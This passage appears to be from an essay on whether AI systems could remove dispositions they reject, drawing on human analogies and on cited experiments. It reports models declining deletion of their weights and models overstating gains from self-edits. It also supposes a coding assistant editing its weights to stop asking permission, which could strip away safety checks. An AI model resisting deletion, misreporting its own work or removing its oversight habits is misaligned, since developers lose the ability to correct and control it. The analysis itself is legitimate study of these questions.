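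An AI with better tools for changing itself still needs a reason to reject a disposition, and what it objects to may depend on how it learned to describe itself. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to identify with their weights declined to have those weights deleted 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. Models trained to identify with their model family became 17 to 35 points less likely to refuse most other kinds of change. The training text had not mentioned preferences or actions. An AI might therefore protect one trait and give up another because of what it had learned to count as itself.

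A person can always try to change, but most models in use have no access to their own weights, which the companies that run them control. An AI may also have no wish to try. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. When the models had no assigned goal, they tended to write down values they already held, and in 15 of 18 runs they declared themselves finished. This doesn't prove that they had no dispositions they would reject, since nobody asked them to look for any. But even a brief wish to change might be enough for an AI, because the sessions that produced the largest gains for Fan and colleagues took a few hours.

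Testing edits on copies may be the greatest advantage an AI would have in making a first change to itself. A woman with a bad temper can't try out five calmer versions of herself and keep the best one. But the tests help only if the AI uses them well. In one of Stroganov's runs, GPT-4o wrote 101 versions of its prompt and repeatedly described them as improvements. A blind judge compared answers from before and after 20 of GPT-4o's changes and could not reliably tell any of the pairs apart. GPT-5.1's changes made its answers worse more often than better (8 comparisons against 3, with 7 undecided). None of the 631 notes that the six models wrote on their own changes mentioned that an apparent improvement might be due to chance. These models were changing prompts, not weights, and they date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may be more careful. An edit can also do harm because the same part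 of a network may serve several functions, a problem that drugs and surgery share.

An edit to an AI's weights needs no daily effort to maintain, and an AI has no body to put it through withdrawal or make it hungry. But some edits don't last, because later training can bring the behaviour back. Undoing a mistake is technically easy if someone has saved the old weights, but Salib points out that a version whose goals have shifted would not want to go back. The old version, or a person, therefore has to compare the two before the new version takes over. Fan and colleagues recommend that a person approve every new version.

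### A trained habit of asking permission

A coding assistant trained to ask before it deletes any file might judge asking pointless for temporary files it created a minute earlier.

The assistant could easily notice the habit if it could read its logs, which might show 400 requests and 400 approvals. Its description of itself from memory would be less reliable. It might report that it asks only when something important is at stake, because that is how a sensible assistant would behave.

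It is less clear whether the assistant rejects the habit of asking for approval. A driver can know that her seat belt has made no difference on any trip so far and still be glad she always wears it. Suppose each request takes ten seconds, and one in 1,000 prevents a mistake that would waste eight hours of work. A thousand requests then take less than three hours and save eight, although 999 of them were pointless. At those odds, 400 requests in a row would all win approval about 67% of the time, so the assistant can't conclude from its logs that the habit is useless. It might also endorse the habit because it agrees that its developers should be able to check on it, even if it finds a particular request silly.

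If an AI does reject its habit of asking permission, the habit may get in the way of removing it. An assistant that asks before deleting a file will probably also ask before changing its weights, and its developers may refuse. The assistant could still leave itself a note not to ask about temporary files, but that would only suppress the habit.

Suppose the assistant has access to its weights and goes ahead. It compares its activations when it asks before deleting temporary files with those when it doesn't, subtracts some of the difference, and tries the result on a copy. The copy now deletes the files without asking. But the same activations may also make the assistant check before it overwrites a customer's database. A test that covered only temporary files would miss the loss of that check, for much the same reason that the 9-billion model's test missed the harm it had done.

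The change would last until later training again rewarded asking for permission. If the edit had gone too far, the assistant might not correct it, because a version that cares less about permission would see little wrong with the change. The developers would have to catch the mistake by comparing the new version with the old one. They might also object to an edit that worked perfectly, since they trained the assistant to ask so that people would stay in control.

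### From people to AI

The human cases tempt people to draw three conclusions about AI, and each depends on why people failed, succeeded or changed their minds.

People are often stuck with dispositions they reject, but this implies the same for an AI only where the cause of the human failure is also present in the AI. Many people, such as those who fasted to lose an attraction, failed because they had no method that could change the disposition. An AI that could find and change the relevant weights would not have this problem. Other causes could also apply to an AI, including poor self-knowledge and surroundings that restore a disposition (in a model's case, further training).

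The human record therefore can't supply a failure rate for AI. The success rate of attempts to quit smoking, for example, depends on nicotine, on cigarettes being for sale everywhere, and on how people cope with stress. The record is still relevant in a more limited way, because it shows that people can notice and reject a disposition without removing it. Anyone who thinks that noticing and rejecting a disposition guarantees its removal in an AI needs to explain how.

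The opposite inference starts from cases where people succeeded. Exposure therapy reduces fears that knowledge alone does not, and some smokers lost the urge to smoke after damage to the insula. If better tools help people this much, an AI with far better tools might remove almost any disposition it rejected. This follows only if the tool reaches the cause of the disposition without damaging something the AI values, the change lasts without upkeep, and the AI chooses to use the tool. Most medical treatments for people are not selective enough or do not last. The 27-billion-parameter model's edits suggest that a model can roughly meet the first condition for one simple fault.

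The experiment doesn't test the third condition, because the model was following a request. People often leave good tools unused, as most people with phobias do. Still, an AI that had access to its weights, firmly rejected a disposition and had a reliable test for it would probably succeed more often than people do. Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation is plausible under those conditions, but none of the experiments so far has combined them.

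The remaining inference is that an AI might come to accept a disposition it once rejected, as many gay people did after trying for years to change. This could happen only if the disposition lasted long enough for the AI to reconsider it, and if the AI's judgement were open to revision. Fast editing makes the first condition less likely to hold, because an AI could delete in an afternoon a trait that it would have come to value a year later.

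People may also be unusually good at growing attached to what they already have. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe someone who has driven the same route to the shops a hundred times and misses it after moving away. The drive began as a means to an end, but the person came to value it for itself. An AI that kept means and ends apart would not grow fond of its old habits in this way. Models can produce the language of self-acceptance. When Stroganov told GPT-5.1 to make itself happier, it wrote itself permissions such as "It is okay to plainly like how you work." But it was following an instruction, and nothing suggests that it had disliked how it worked before.

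An AI that can edit its weights could also come to re-endorse a disposition it had rejected by deleting its objection, which people can't do directly. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who wants not to want the drug, could become a willing one overnight this way. Removing either the disposition or the objection would end the conflict between them. An AI that revises itself according to its current preferences should normally remove the disposition, because the objection is one of those preferences. But it might remove the objection if it mainly wanted the conflict to stop, or if the objection were easier to find in the weights. Its developers could also remove the objection without asking it.
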